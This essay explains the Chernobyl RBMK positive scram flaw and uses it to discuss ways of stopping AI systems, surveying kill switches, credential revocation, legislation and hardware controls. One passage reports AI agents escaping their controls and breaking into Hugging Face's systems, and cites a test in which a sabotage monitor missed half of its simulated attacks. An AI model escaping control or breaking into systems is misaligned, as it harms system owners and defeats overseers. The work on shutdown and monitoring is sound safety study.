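# The Chernobyl shutdown flaw as a precedent for AI shutdown mechanisms that briefly raise hazard

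## How a reactor is shut down, and the ways of stopping an AI system

On 26 April 1986, an operator at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine pressed the emergency shutdown button for the fourth reactor. Control rods designed to stop the nuclear reaction began to enter the core, but at first they sped up the reaction in its lower part. Seconds later, a power surge destroyed the reactor.

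The Chernobyl reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type, and the shutdown flaw was part of its design. A. K. Kalugin, a Soviet reactor specialist, wrote in 1990 that in some cases the RBMK's protection system "could even briefly increase its power". A Soviet commission quoted him in a report included in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), the International Atomic Energy Agency's second review of the causes. His remark does not settle how much the shutdown contributed to the accident, because the agency's experts also found other weaknesses that could have set off much the same event.

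Developers and legislators are now working on ways to stop AI systems. "Stopping" can mean at least seven different actions, from refusing a single request to cutting the power to a data centre. Whether stopping a system could also briefly increase the danger depends partly on which action is meant.

### Reactivity and delayed neutrons

A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases two or three new neutrons, and some of these go on to split further nuclei. The rest leak out of the core or end up in materials that absorb them. If each generation of neutrons is exactly as large as the last, the chain reaction sustains itself and power stays constant. Engineers write *k* for the size of one generation divided by the size of the generation before it, and they define reactivity, ρ, as

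ρ = (k − 1) / k

Reactivity is zero in a steady reactor, positive when power rises and negative when it falls. Its values are small. In an example from the US Department of Energy training text *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, k is 1.002, so reactivity is about 0.002, and 1,000 neutrons become 1,105 after fifty generations. How quickly that rise happens depends on how long each generation takes.

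Fission releases most neutrons almost instantly, and these are called prompt neutrons. A small share appear milliseconds to minutes later, as fragments of the split nuclei decay. DOE's *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993) defines this share as the delayed neutron fraction, β, which is a little under one per cent for uranium-235.

That small share of delayed neutrons makes reactors controllable. While reactivity is well below β, prompt neutrons alone cannot keep the reaction going. Each increase depends on delayed neutrons, so power climbs over seconds or minutes, which gives machinery and people time to respond. Once reactivity reaches β, prompt neutrons are enough to sustain the reaction, and the reactor is "prompt critical". Beyond that point, power can multiply in fractions of a second. Engineers therefore often state reactivity in multiples of β, because this shows how close a reactor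 is to a runaway. Half a β produces a manageable rise, while two β produces a runaway.

A worked example from the IAEA assumes a reactivity of 0.012, or 1.71β, and a neutron lifetime of 60 microseconds. Without delayed neutrons, the neutron population would grow about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and almost 500-million-fold in a tenth. Growth in a real reactor would be slower because the delayed neutrons take no part in the fast growth. Subtracting β from the reactivity to account for this gives a factor of roughly 4,000 in a tenth of a second. Neutrons last longer in a large graphite core, so an RBMK would respond more slowly still, but far too fast for a person to intervene. DOE's *Reactor Kinetics* (1993) treats β as a convenient marker on a curve that steepens smoothly, so a reactor just below β is already hard to control.

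Two kinds of material set the reactivity. A moderator slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. An absorber removes neutrons from the reaction by capturing them. Control rods contain an absorber, usually a compound of boron. A scram is the rapid insertion of such absorbers to shut the reactor down in an emergency. In an ordinary reactor, a scram pushes reactivity well below zero and the chain reaction dies away. The core still needs cooling afterwards because the radioactive products of past fissions continue to release heat.

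One of those products, xenon-135, also matters because it absorbs neutrons extremely strongly. Nearly all of it comes from the decay of iodine-135, which has a half-life of between six and seven hours. At steady power, neutrons and radioactive decay together remove xenon as fast as it forms. When operators reduce power, fewer neutrons are available to destroy xenon, while the iodine already in the core keeps decaying into it, so xenon builds up for hours. The DOE puts the peak at ten to eleven hours after a full shutdown, and seven to eight hours after a cut from full to half power. Operators who want to keep the reactor running through this "xenon poisoning" have to compensate by withdrawing control rods, which leaves fewer rods in the core.

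### The RBMK in outline

The Soviet Union designed the RBMK reactor in the mid-1960s, and Energy Encyclopedia's *Reaktor Bolshoy Moshchnosti Kanalnyy, RBMK* lists seven still operating in 2025. The core is a stack of graphite blocks with vertical channels through it. Chernobyl's fourth unit had 1,660 fuel channels, each a metal tube 80 millimetres across. Water entered from below, boiled as it rose past the fuel, and left as a mixture of water and steam. The steam drove two turbines. Another 211 channels held movable absorber rods, most of which entered from above.

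An RBMK uses graphite as its moderator and water as its coolant, a combination that no other type of power reactor uses, according to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*. In most Western reactors, water both cools the core and slows the neutrons. If it boils away, neutrons no longer slow down properly, fewer of them cause fission, and power drops without anyone intervening. In an RBMK, the graphite keeps slowing the neutrons when water turns to steam, but the steam absorbs fewer of them than the water did, so reactivity rises.

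Engineers call bubbles of steam voids, and the change in reactivity as steam replaces water is the void coefficient. In the RBMK, this coefficient changed as the fuel burned up. With fresh fuel, the IAEA reported, losing all the coolant would have changed reactivity by −2β, which is safe. With the mix of partly used fuel present in normal long-term operation, the same loss would have added 4β to 5β, several times the threshold for a prompt runaway. This was largely because operators installed extra absorbers in a new core and removed them as the fuel burned up. Measurements at Chernobyl's first unit put the coefficient at −0.16β with 215 of these absorbers in place and +4.9β with 39. The fourth unit had only one of these absorbers left when it was due to stop for maintenance in April 1986.

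The designers had calculated that if a coolant pipe broke, reactivity would rise to +2β as the water boiled and then fall below zero, so the reactor would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980, 1985 and 1987 showed instead that reactivity would rise to +5β and the reactor would not shut itself down.

A reactor with a positive void coefficient can still be stable, because fuel gets hotter as power rises, and hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons, which lowers reactivity. In the RBMK, the net effect of a rise in power on reactivity was still negative at ordinary power levels. Under the conditions of the accident, the steam effect outweighed everything else, so more power made more steam, which raised power further. The Soviet commission noted that the available measurements covered only power levels above half the rated figure, and that nobody had calculated the coefficients below that.

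The core was also unusually large, at 7 metres high and 11.8 metres across, so neutrons in one region had little influence on distant ones. The IAEA says operators had to control it almost as if it were several independent reactors. Uneven xenon makes control harder. The DOE text describes oscillations in large cores that change local power by a factor of three or more while total power barely changes. With a void coefficient near +5β, power could become unevenly distributed around an RBMK core in about three minutes.

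The average reactivity of the whole core can therefore be misleading during a shutdown. Inserting absorbers may lower reactivity overall but raise it in one region, if the insertion also favours the reaction there. The RBMK's rods could do this because graphite hung below the absorber. A region large enough to sustain its own chain reaction can run away even if the rest of the core does not.

### The levels at which people can stop an AI system

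Unlike a reactor, an AI system has no core where everything important happens. A language model runs on servers, often in several data centres. An agent is a program that calls such a model repeatedly and acts on the answers through other software, such as by sending messages, editing files or placing orders. It does this using credentials, the digital keys that other services accept. The model, the agent and the services may belong to three different companies. An interrupt, meaning any outside action that stops or pauses the system, acts on only part of this arrangement, and other parts always keep running.

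| Where the interrupt acts | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A single call to the model | The agent, which can try again |
| One session or agent | Further calls by that agent | Other agents, and jobs this one has already started elsewhere |
| Credentials | New access to outside services | The agent's own program, and access that is still valid |
| A whole account | All of one customer's agents | Actions that outside services have already accepted |
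| A deployed model | Everyone's use of it through the provider | Other models, copies held elsewhere, and customers' software that expects answers |
| A training run | Further changes to a model in development | Saved versions, models already in use, and the chips |
| Servers or their power | All computation on those machines | The same system on other machines, and whatever depended on the servers |

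Each row lists a broader interrupt than the row above, but a broader interrupt does not include the narrower ones. Switching off a model leaves its agents' credentials valid, so a different model could use them. Revoking an agent's credentials does not stop its program from calling the model.

Current products cover mostly the upper rows. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account, as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reported in September 2026. *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, MuleSoft's instructions to customers, describes a narrower mechanism than the name suggests, a rule at a gateway between agents and a model. A separate rule flags suspicious behaviour, a person reviews it, and if that person chooses quarantine, the gateway blocks the agent's calls.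 Customers have to install the rule on each gateway they want to protect, and it identifies an agent only by an exact match of its identifier. An agent with another route to a model could presumably carry on. Operators can reverse the quarantine within seconds, so a false alarm does little harm, which should make them readier to use the switch.

Okta, a company that manages digital identities, describes a manual procedure for stopping an AI agent by cutting off its credentials. An administrator disables the agent's record, the linked application and the server that authorises access. The agent then cannot obtain new tokens, the temporary passes it shows to other services. Tokens it already holds keep working until they expire unless the administrator revokes them separately, so the agent may still be able to act for some time after it is disabled.

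AgentValet, a smaller vendor, offers a stop at the account level. Its *Suspend all agents* button suspends every agent a customer has. Calls in progress fail at their next request, and queued approvals expire unanswered. The vendor suggests using the button after a key leaks or before going on holiday. It is simple to use, but it takes no account of which tasks are half done.

According to Axios, the AI laboratories' own arrangements rely on monitoring. OpenAI overhauled its procedures after agents escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An automated monitor now reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can dismiss the alarm within half an hour. OpenAI says this system would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in. A shutdown that depends on a monitor cannot stop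 behaviour the monitor misses, and Anthropic has concentrated on whether its monitors notice sabotage. Of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed the same 20 in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

Legislators have focused on withdrawing whole models. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill by US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most advanced models to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down in a catastrophic emergency, according to Lieu's office. The sponsors also want the Department of Homeland Security to have the authority to order a shutdown. The German broadcaster DW pointed out that the company would have to disable or slow down several separate technical processes rather than throw a physical switch.

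Another way to stop an AI system is to halt its training or shut down the machines it runs on, but finding the hardware is often difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that authorities must know where AI chips are before they can inspect them or shut them down. It proposes tracking shipments, building location checks into the chips, and concentrating computing in a small number of registered and inspected data centres. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed chips that would not run without a valid licence. It conceded that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against tampering, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. For now a company can turn off individual servers, but a powerful AI system runs across many of them, and Axios found no single switch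 that would stop it.

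## How the control rods could speed up the reaction before stopping it

Snell and Howieson (1991), in *Chernobyl*, compare a reactor's control rods to the throttle of a petrol engine. Moving the rods in lowers the power, and moving them out raises it. RBMK rods worked that way over most of their travel, but a rod lowered from its highest position pushed a column of water out of the bottom of the core. That water had been absorbing neutrons, so displacing it raised reactivity there while the rod's neutron-absorbing section was still near the top. Under some conditions, this increase exceeded the reduction from the absorber, and an emergency shutdown sped up the reaction for a few seconds, which engineers call the positive scram effect.

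### The rod and its displacer

Most RBMK rods had two working parts. The upper part, called the absorber, was 5 metres long and contained boron. A 4.5-metre length of graphite, called the displacer, hung 1.25 metres below it on a linkage. The two parts moved together in their own vertical channel, which was filled with water from a separate cooling circuit. By the IAEA's figures, 175 of the 211 rods at Chernobyl's fourth unit were of this kind. Of the rest, 24 were shorter and entered from below, and 12 were used for automatic control and had no displacer.

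The graphite displacer kept water from filling the channel when an operator raised the absorber. Water also captures neutrons, so without the displacer, raising the rod would only have replaced a strong absorber with a weaker one. Graphite captures far fewer neutrons than water, so the same movement changed reactivity more, and each rod gave operators a wider range of control.

The same property of water causes the RBMK's positive void coefficient, so pushing water out of a control channel raises reactivity much as boiling it away in a fuel channel does.

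The problem arose because the displacer was shorter than the 7-metre core. A displacer as long as the core would have left no water in the channel of a withdrawn rod. A 1965 draft of the RBMK had absorbers and displacers 7 metres long, but the designers later shortened them. In the version they built, the displacer of a fully withdrawn rod sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 metres of water above it and 1.25 metres below.

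### The rod's movement, step by step

The RBMK's full emergency shutdown, AZ-5 (called EPS-5 in the IAEA's English text), drove the rods in at about 0.4 metres per second. The rods fitted their channels so closely that the water around them acted like the fluid in a shock absorber, and full insertion took 18 seconds. At a steady 0.4 metres per second, a rod that started from the top would have moved like this:

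| Time | Distance moved | Top of the core | Bottom of the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 1.25 m of water | 1.25 m of water |
| 1.5 s | 0.6 m | 0.6 m of absorber, then water | 0.65 m of water, with graphite above it |
| 3.1 s | 1.25 m | 1.25 m of absorber, then water | Graphite only |
| 11.3 s | 4.5 m | Absorber | Water from the gap above the displacer starts to arrive |
| 14.4 s | 5.75 m | Absorber | Absorber starts to arrive |

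In the first three seconds, the lowest 1.25 metres of the core gains reactivity as the graphite displacer replaces water, while the top loses reactivity as absorber replaces water. The bottom then gains no more from the displacer but keeps what it has gained for another eight seconds.

The channel as a whole absorbs more neutrons from the start. Over those first three seconds, 1.25 metres of absorber replace 1.25 metres of water, while the length of graphite inside the core stays the same. The scram could therefore raise reactivity only if changes at the bottom of the core affected it much more than changes at the top.

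The graphite displacer was nearly as long as the rod's absorber and was already inside the core when the rod began to move. Popular accounts often describe small graphite "tips" that entered the core ahead of the absorber. Mercier et al. (2021), who simulated the rods with a code that follows individual neutrons, also use the phrase "graphite tip", but the dimensions they give rule out a small tip entering from outside the core. The difference affects both where the danger arose and how long it lasted. A tip entering at the top would have added reactivity there, and the absorber right behind it would have cancelled the gain within moments. The displacer added reactivity at the bottom of the core, nearly six metres below the absorber on the same rod.

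Soviet specialists told the IAEA in 1986 that the large number of rods made up for their slow movement. That would be true if every rod began to reduce reactivity as soon as it moved. But when most rods start from the top, more rods also push more columns of water out of the bottom of the core at once. The 24 short rods entered from below, where reactivity was rising, so they could have helped, but the emergency signal at Chernobyl's fourth unit did not move them.

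### Why the shape of the power profile decided the outcome

An absorber has an effect only where there are neutrons to capture. The neutron flux, φ, measures how many neutrons are passing through a given place. In the simplest reactor theory, a small change in absorption counts in proportion to the square of the flux at that height:

Δρ ∝ −∫ ΔΣ(z) φ(z)² dz

Here ΔΣ(z) is the change in absorption at height z. The flux is squared because a change in absorption where flux is high affects more neutrons, and each of those neutrons is more likely to lead to further fissions. If the flux at the bottom of the core is three times the flux at the top, a change in absorption at the bottom has nine times the effect of the same change at the top. A 1980 Soviet study, summarised in the IAEA volume, found that the power distribution in an RBMK could become so uneven at low power that rods near the peak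 were tens of times as effective as rods far from it.

When the neutron flux has a single peak midway up the core, absorption at the top and bottom affects reactivity about equally. The scram then reduces reactivity, because boron absorbs neutrons much more strongly than water does.

An RBMK's profile could also have two humps, one in the upper part of the core and one in the lower. This happened when the fuel was partly used up, nearly all the rods were at the top, and more xenon had collected in the middle of the core than at its ends. The Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published called such a profile perfectly normal for a reactor in that state. The fourth unit had one just before the accident, with the larger hump at the top.

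A dip in the middle indicates that the two ends of the core are running almost separately. The results of Mercier et al. imply that a neutron is typically captured about 14 centimetres from where it was produced, a fiftieth of the core's height. Neutrons from the top can affect the bottom only through many generations in between, and xenon in the middle absorbs a large share of those neutrons. The commission also cites calculations that put the critical height, the height of core that can sustain a chain reaction by itself, at 0.7 to 2.0 metres, depending on the state of the core. The displacer pushed out a column of water 1.25 metres tall, so the rods were changing the reactivity of a region about as tall as the critical height.

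Weak coupling explains how a scram could first lower reactivity and then raise it. The absorber reduces the flux in the upper part of the core, while the lower part gains reactivity and its flux rises. As the neutrons become concentrated lower down, the absorber has less effect on reactivity and the displacer has more, so the neutrons become still more concentrated there. The commission called this a "rocker" effect. A second group of Soviet experts, whose report appears in the same IAEA volume, described three computer models of the accident. In all three, reactivity fell for about one second, then the peak of the flux moved to the bottom of the core and reactivity rose.

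Chan and Dastur (1989), in *The Sensitivity of Positive Scram Reactivity to Neutronic Decoupling in the RBMK-1000*, calculated the effect of a scram for many profiles. The scram added reactivity for concave profiles, which dip in the middle, and removed it for convex profiles, which bulge in the middle. For concave profiles, the amount added hardly changed over a wide range of distortions. They concluded that the scram at Chernobyl probably added some reactivity, unless a significant number of absorbers were in the core just before the accident. Their result is useful because nobody can reconstruct that night's profile exactly, and in their calculation, whether a scram adds or removes reactivity depends on whether the profile is concave or convex.

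The simulation by Mercier et al. shows a similar change of sign. They modelled a block of nine channels, seven with fuel and two with control rods, in an infinitely wide core. Starting to insert the rods lowered reactivity by 0.00344 with no xenon, but raised it by 0.00396 with heavy xenon in the upper half, a little over half of β if β is 0.007. The size of that increase probably does not apply to the real reactor, because the model has more than twice as many control channels per fuel channel as Chernobyl had, and it puts the xenon in the upper half, whereas at Chernobyl the xenon was heaviest in the middle.

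At low power, operators could not tell which kind of profile the reactor had. The automatic system that used detectors inside the core worked only above a tenth of full power. The detectors beside the core were all at mid-height, so they could not show how power was distributed between top and bottom.

### A toy example with two separate halves

An invented example shows how total power can rise during a shutdown that lowers reactivity on average. Suppose the core has two halves that exchange no neutrons, each running steadily. The upper half produces 60 units of power and the lower half 40. A scram suddenly lowers the upper half's reactivity by 1β. It raises the lower half's reactivity by 0.5β in one case and 0.9β in another.

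Prompt neutrons respond to such a change almost at once, while the supply of delayed neutrons still reflects the old power. If n is the number of neutrons in one half, n₀ the number before the change and Λ the time per generation, then just after the change

dn/dt = [(ρ − β)n + βn₀] / Λ

The first term in the bracket describes the prompt neutrons and the second the delayed supply. The rapid change ends when the bracket reaches zero, which happens at

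n = n₀ × β / (β − ρ)

Engineers call this the prompt jump. The factor β/(β − ρ) is 0.5 for the upper half. For the lower half, it is 2 in the first case and 10 in the second.

| | Before the scram | Lower half at +0.5β | Lower half at +0.9β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Lower half | 40 | 80 | 400 |
| Total power | 100 | 110 | 430 |
| Sum of the two reactivities | 0 | −0.5β | −0.1β |

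The summed reactivity is negative in both cases. If the core were a single unit with that reactivity, power would fall to about 67 units in the first case and 91 in the second. The flux-squared formula also gives a negative result if it is applied to the starting profile. Both calculations are wrong because they assume that the profile doesn't change. The upper half can lose at most the 60 units it started with, but the lower half's jump has no such limit and grows faster and faster as its reactivity approaches β.

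The model is only an illustration. Its reactivities are not estimates for the RBMK, and it leaves out several things that would change the totals:

- Real halves exchange some neutrons, which holds them together and weakens the effect.
- Rods take seconds to move, so the change is not sudden.
- Hotter fuel would restrain the lower half, while extra steam would drive it higher.
- Close to β the jump is slow. At +0.9β it could take more than a second in a graphite core, where a generation lasts roughly a millisecond.

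After the jump, delayed neutrons build up in the lower half and die away in the upper half, so the difference between the two halves keeps growing.

### The operating reactivity margin

The number of rods that started from the top depended on how the operators were running the reactor. Their closest measure of this number was the operating reactivity margin (ORM), which is the reactivity the core would gain if operators withdrew every rod, divided by the reactivity that one standard rod controls. At an ORM of 15, the absorbers still in the core control as much reactivity as 15 standard rods.

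Both the IAEA and the World Nuclear Association call this definition imprecise. Part of the difficulty is that a rod's worth depends on the power profile. Using data recorded about a minute before the accident, analysts calculated an ORM of 1.9 rods with an assumed standard profile and 6 to 8 rods with the measured one.

According to the Soviet commission's report in the IAEA volume, calculations made after the accident gave very different responses to a scram at different margins:

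- **About 30 rods:** the scram introduced strong negative reactivity.
- **About 15 rods:** it introduced less than one β of negative reactivity in the first six seconds.
- **7 rods:** the reactivity it introduced was positive for the first eight seconds.

The rod's geometry helps explain these results. After eight seconds, a rod that started from the top has moved 3.2 metres, so its absorber has not yet reached the lower half of the core. The commission's case of 30 rods corresponds to about 100 actual rods, each lowered by 1.4 metres. Those rods have already pushed out their lower columns of water, and their absorbers start well inside the core, where they capture many neutrons after moving only a little further.

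A much more dangerous arrangement of rods can have the same ORM. Thirty rods fully inserted and all the others fully withdrawn would also give an ORM of about 30, but most of the rods would have water below their displacers. The IAEA's experts said that Chernobyl's staff apparently believed any arrangement was safe as long as the ORM was at least 15, and that this was "far from true".

The operating rules set limits on the ORM, but treated it as a means of keeping power evenly distributed. The normal range at full power was 26 to 30 rods. Running below 26 required the chief engineer's permission, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down immediately. If the margin fell to 15 during a restart and kept falling, they had to drop all the rods. The rules therefore required operators to respond to a low margin with a shutdown, which the low margin itself made unreliable. At 15 rods the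 scram was already weak, and if an operator acted late, it might increase reactivity.

A reactor could reach this condition without any mistake by its operators. The Soviet commission described an RBMK running at full power with a permitted ORM of 26 rods. Its automatic controls then cut its power to 200–300 megawatts of heat, less than a tenth of the full level. Xenon would build up, and after about an hour the ORM could fall below 15 rods. The commission judged that shutting the reactor down at that point could have led to much the same events as on 26 April, but it did not present a calculation for this case.

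A low ORM also made the reactor more dangerous by making the void coefficient more positive. *The Physical Basis for the Void Reactivity Effect* (Chan and Dastur, 1989) identified the mechanism that links the coefficient to the number of absorber rods in the core. Withdrawing rods therefore left more columns of water for a scram to push out and made the reactor respond more strongly to any steam produced by the resulting rise in power.

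The operators had no continuous reading of the ORM. According to the IAEA, the computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to process some 4,000 inputs. A low value did not trigger an automatic shutdown.

### How large the effect could be

Estimates of the effect's strength vary much more than estimates of its direction. In all three Soviet models in the IAEA volume, the flux moved downwards, but total power surged to about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting level. In one Soviet calculation, varying the starting profile within a range of 20 per cent changed the power after 6.5 seconds from 31 to 64 times the starting level.

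That sensitivity need not contradict Chan and Dastur's finding that the size of the effect hardly depends on the exact profile. They calculated reactivity, whereas the Soviet models calculated power, and when reactivity is near β, a small difference in reactivity produces a large difference in power. In the prompt-jump formula, raising reactivity from 0.8β to 0.9β doubles the calculated power.

D'Angelo's (1997) *Sensitivity Study of the Positive Scram Effect Relevant to the Chernobyl Accident* used a French three-dimensional code to test how much the starting power profile mattered. With a profile similar to the one recorded about two minutes before the power surge, the first few seconds closely matched the simulation in the IAEA volume. The power rise was too weak to explain the alarms from all the detectors beside the core three seconds after the shutdown signal. The positive scram effect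 could reproduce those alarms only if the power profile had become more distorted in the lower part of the core. This is possible, since the last full set of readings dated from 70 seconds before the shutdown, and the Soviet commission accepted that conditions might have changed in that time.

Steam could add far more reactivity than the rods. *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, a study from the Italian research agency ENEA, estimated both contributions for a range of fuel conditions, displacer models and rod positions. Boiling in the fuel channels contributed the most, and the rods contributed only a small part of the total. These calculations compare amounts of reactivity but do not follow the order of events. The order matters because a small addition of reactivity from the rods could raise power at the bottom of the core, which would boil more water. Losing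 all the coolant could add up to 5β, so steam could soon add much more reactivity than the rods that had started the rise.

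## What the emergency shutdown did on 26 April 1986

The staff at Chernobyl's fourth unit were testing a source of backup power when the accident happened. A plant that loses its electricity supply still has to pump water through the core, and a turbine keeps spinning for a while after operators cut off its steam. The test would show whether the slowing turbine could generate enough electricity for the pumps. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, staff had tried this the year before, but the voltage fell too quickly, and they now had new voltage regulators to try.

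Operators began lowering the power just after 1 a.m. on 25 April. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, compared with 3,200 at full power. By 7 a.m. the ORM had fallen to 13.2 rods, below the 15 at which the rules required an immediate shutdown, but they kept the reactor running. In the afternoon the grid controller in Kiev asked them to postpone the test, so the reactor stayed at about half power until 11 p.m. By then the ORM had recovered to 26 rods.

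At 00:28 on 26 April, during a switch from one automatic control system to another, power dropped to about 30 megawatts. The Soviet commission whose report the IAEA published could not establish why. Xenon was building up again at the low power, and the operators had to withdraw more rods to raise it. By 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, about 6 per cent of full power, and they decided to run the test at that level. Nearly all the rods were now at the top, and analysts later calculated an ORM of about 8.

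The operators also switched on two extra pumps, as the test plan required. The added flow reduced the steam in the core, which lowered reactivity, so they withdrew still more rods. The water entering the core was within about 3°C of boiling.

| Time | Seconds after AZ-5 | Recorded event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:23:04 | −36 | Valves cut off the turbine's steam, and four of the eight pumps begin to slow |
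| 01:23:40 | 0 | An operator presses AZ-5, and the rods start to move |
| 01:23:43 | 3 | Alarms for high power (above 530 megawatts) and for a fast rise in power |
| 01:23:46 | 6 | The four slowing pumps disconnect |
| 01:23:47 | 7 | Flow through the other four pumps drops by 40 per cent, and steam pressure jumps |
| 01:23:49 | 9 | Pressure alarm in the space around the core, a sign of a ruptured fuel channel |
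| 01:24 | about 20 | The operating log notes severe shocks and rods that stopped before reaching the bottom |

A rod moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 3.6 metres in nine seconds, which fits the commission's view that the rods jammed about halfway down.

The main recording program did not store the reactor's power or reactivity, tracked only nine of the 211 rods, and stopped recording three times in the final hour. Accounts of what happened inside the core after AZ-5 therefore depend on calculation.

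Distinguishing three terms makes the dispute over the cause easier to follow. The trigger is the event that started the power rise, the amplifier is what made it so large, and the preconditions are the features of the reactor's state that allowed both.

### Whether power was already rising

In 1986 Soviet officials told the IAEA that the test itself had set off the accident. They said the slowing pumps sent less water through the core, more of it boiled, and the positive void coefficient turned the extra steam into extra power. If so, the operators might have pressed AZ-5 because they saw the power rising. In 1992 the IAEA's experts kept part of this account, judging that growing steam had probably added some reactivity.

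The measurements give little support to the idea that power was already rising before the operator pressed the shutdown button. The flow of water fell by only 10 to 15 per cent in the 35 seconds after the valves closed, and Soviet and American modellers both found that the resulting steam added a negligible amount of reactivity. If power had been rising, the automatic control rods would have moved in to counter it, and a recorded signal shows that they had not done so up to ten seconds before the button was pressed. The commission looked for a hidden runaway and found none, though a small rise in those last ten seconds remains possible.

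Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's deputy chief engineer, witnessed the accident. In *Why INSAG has still got it wrong* (1995), he estimated that the falling flow had added about 0.00024 to reactivity, a few hundredths of β, and argued that the automatic controls coped with it. (INSAG is the advisory group that wrote the IAEA's review.) He recalled that the operator pressed the AZ-5 button calmly, to shut the reactor down at the end of the work, and he named two other witnesses who supported this. Dyatlov had reasons to blame the design, because he had drawn up the test programme and chosen to go ahead at 200 megawatts. But the operating rules support his account of why the operator pressed the button, because they listed AZ-5 as one of two ordinary ways to finish a planned shutdown.

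Dyatlov also rejected the IAEA experts' statement that water had begun to boil at or near the bottom of the core. He calculated that boiling at 200 megawatts began right at the top, and the Soviet commission also concluded that steam was present only in the upper part.

Another early theory was that the pumps had failed. Water close to boiling can form bubbles inside a pump and stop it from working. The pumps' designers found that the margin against this was sufficient even at its smallest, about 40 seconds before the runaway.

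In 1986 the Kurchatov Institute, which had scientific oversight of the RBMK, compared 13 proposed explanations for the accident with the records. They included sabotage, hydrogen explosions, burst pipes, a faulty automatic controller and a serious operator error. Twelve contradicted the records, leaving only the effect of the rods' displacers. A burst pipe, for example, would have given different readings of pressure and water level, and later inspections of the pipework found no damage that could have started the accident. This method is limited to the listed explanations and tests each one alone. But the result reflected badly on a reactor the institute had helped to create, so the institute is unlikely to have been biased towards it.

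### Whether the rods alone were enough

The Soviet commission chaired by N. A. Shteynberg concluded that pressing AZ-5 was "the event which initiated the accident". The institute that had designed the reactor disagreed. In a 1990 analysis, it confirmed that the rods had shifted the power into the lower core, but calculated that the surge there was too weak to damage the fuel. It argued that something else must have contributed, such as failing pumps, steam entering the core from below, or safety valves that opened briefly.

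The commission replied that the calculations were too sensitive to support that conclusion. In the study that gave either 31 or 64 times the starting power after 6.5 seconds, the same 20 per cent change in the assumed power profile made the difference between fuel reaching its breaking point in 5 fuel assemblies (the bundles of fuel rods in each channel) and in 40. The commission estimated that wrecking three or four assemblies was enough to destroy the reactor, so even five would have been enough, though only just.

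Thirty-one times the starting power is only about twice the reactor's full power, but the heat was very uneven. In the Soviet models, the most intense part of the core ran at about six times the average, so some fuel would have produced heat at more than ten times the full-power average. In Japanese experiments, similar fuel began to disintegrate at a heat content of 220 calories per gram and exploded into small pieces at 320.

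The commission judged that the substantial damage this study had shown to be possible "did in fact happen". It was partly reasoning backwards from the explosion, but the design institute had a weaker case. The institute had an interest in clearing the rods of blame, and in four years nobody had published quantitative evidence for the extra factors it proposed. In March 1990 its director had signed a joint letter that included the rod design among the deficiencies behind the accident.

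The alarms at three seconds are harder to explain. Power had to rise from 200 to 530 megawatts, a factor of about 2.7, to set off the high-power alarm, and none of the three Soviet models in the IAEA volume reproduced this rise within three seconds. D'Angelo's French simulation did so only if the power profile had become more distorted in the last minute. Dyatlov pointed out that the system recorded events only to the nearest second, so the true interval could have been almost four seconds, and he thought this removed the contradiction. But with the same rounding, the interval could also have been little more than two seconds, which would make the problem worse.

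His other argument is stronger. Operators had occasionally seen the same two alarms after earlier emergency shutdowns and had dismissed them as false. A Kurchatov Institute report quoted by the commission also mentions repeated unusual signals of this kind. If those alarms were real, the rods could cause a rapid power rise even without the turbine test.

Later modelling also points to the rods. Krayushkin and Davydova (2018), in *Thirty Years after the Chernobyl Accident*, used a new version of a reactor code and concluded that the positive scram effect triggered the accident. Both work at the Kurchatov Institute, and Krayushkin had served on the committee that approved one of the Soviet reports in the IAEA volume, so they write as insiders. In Ukraine, Khalimonchuk, Kuchin and Tokarevsky, in *Assessment of Contributions by Void Reactivity Coefficient and End Effect*, modelled the changes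 in the reactor before the accident and the first phase of the accident itself, and found that inserting the rods played a decisive role.

The IAEA's experts were more cautious, calling the reactivity added by the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor" and writing that nobody knew for certain what had started the power rise. Dyatlov objected that this implied a surge was already coming, although no commission had ever found a cause for one. The rods are by far the most likely trigger, and the main uncertainty is what happened in the ten seconds before the operator pressed the button.

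### How steam amplified the surge

Steam probably added far more reactivity than the rods over the accident as a whole, according to estimates in the Italian study *Time-independent neutronic analysis of the Chernobyl accident*. The study also examined two possible causes of a second peak in reactivity. In the first, fuel mixed with water and burst several central channels. In the second, water turned to steam throughout the reactor and the cooling circuit lost pressure.

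In the calculation that gave 31 or 64 times the starting power, power reached between two and four times full power after 6.5 seconds, with some extra steam already included. Nuclear Engineering International estimates that power peaked at 140 to 400 times full power. If both estimates are roughly right, power grew at least another 35-fold in the stages that followed.

The Soviet commission described how this could have happened, but said this part of its account was not based on calculations. In this account, hot fuel in a small region broke up and touched water, which flashed into steam and burst the surrounding channels. The escaping steam partly lifted the structure above the core and jammed the rods. With channels open, the whole cooling circuit lost pressure and water turned to steam across the core, releasing the full void effect at once.

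Mercier, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A simplified analysis of the Chernobyl accident*, suggested a different explanation for the same loss of water. They proposed that the power rise caused by the rods heated the water so quickly that a shock wave travelled along the fuel channels and broke half of them where they joined the steam drums, the vessels that separate steam from water. The pressure would then have dropped, turning much of the water in those channels to steam within about a second. They calculated that the resulting runaway released 165 gigajoules, about as much heat as the reactor produced in 50 seconds at full power. The breakage is a conjecture, and the energy calculation treats the whole core as a single point, so the figure is rough.

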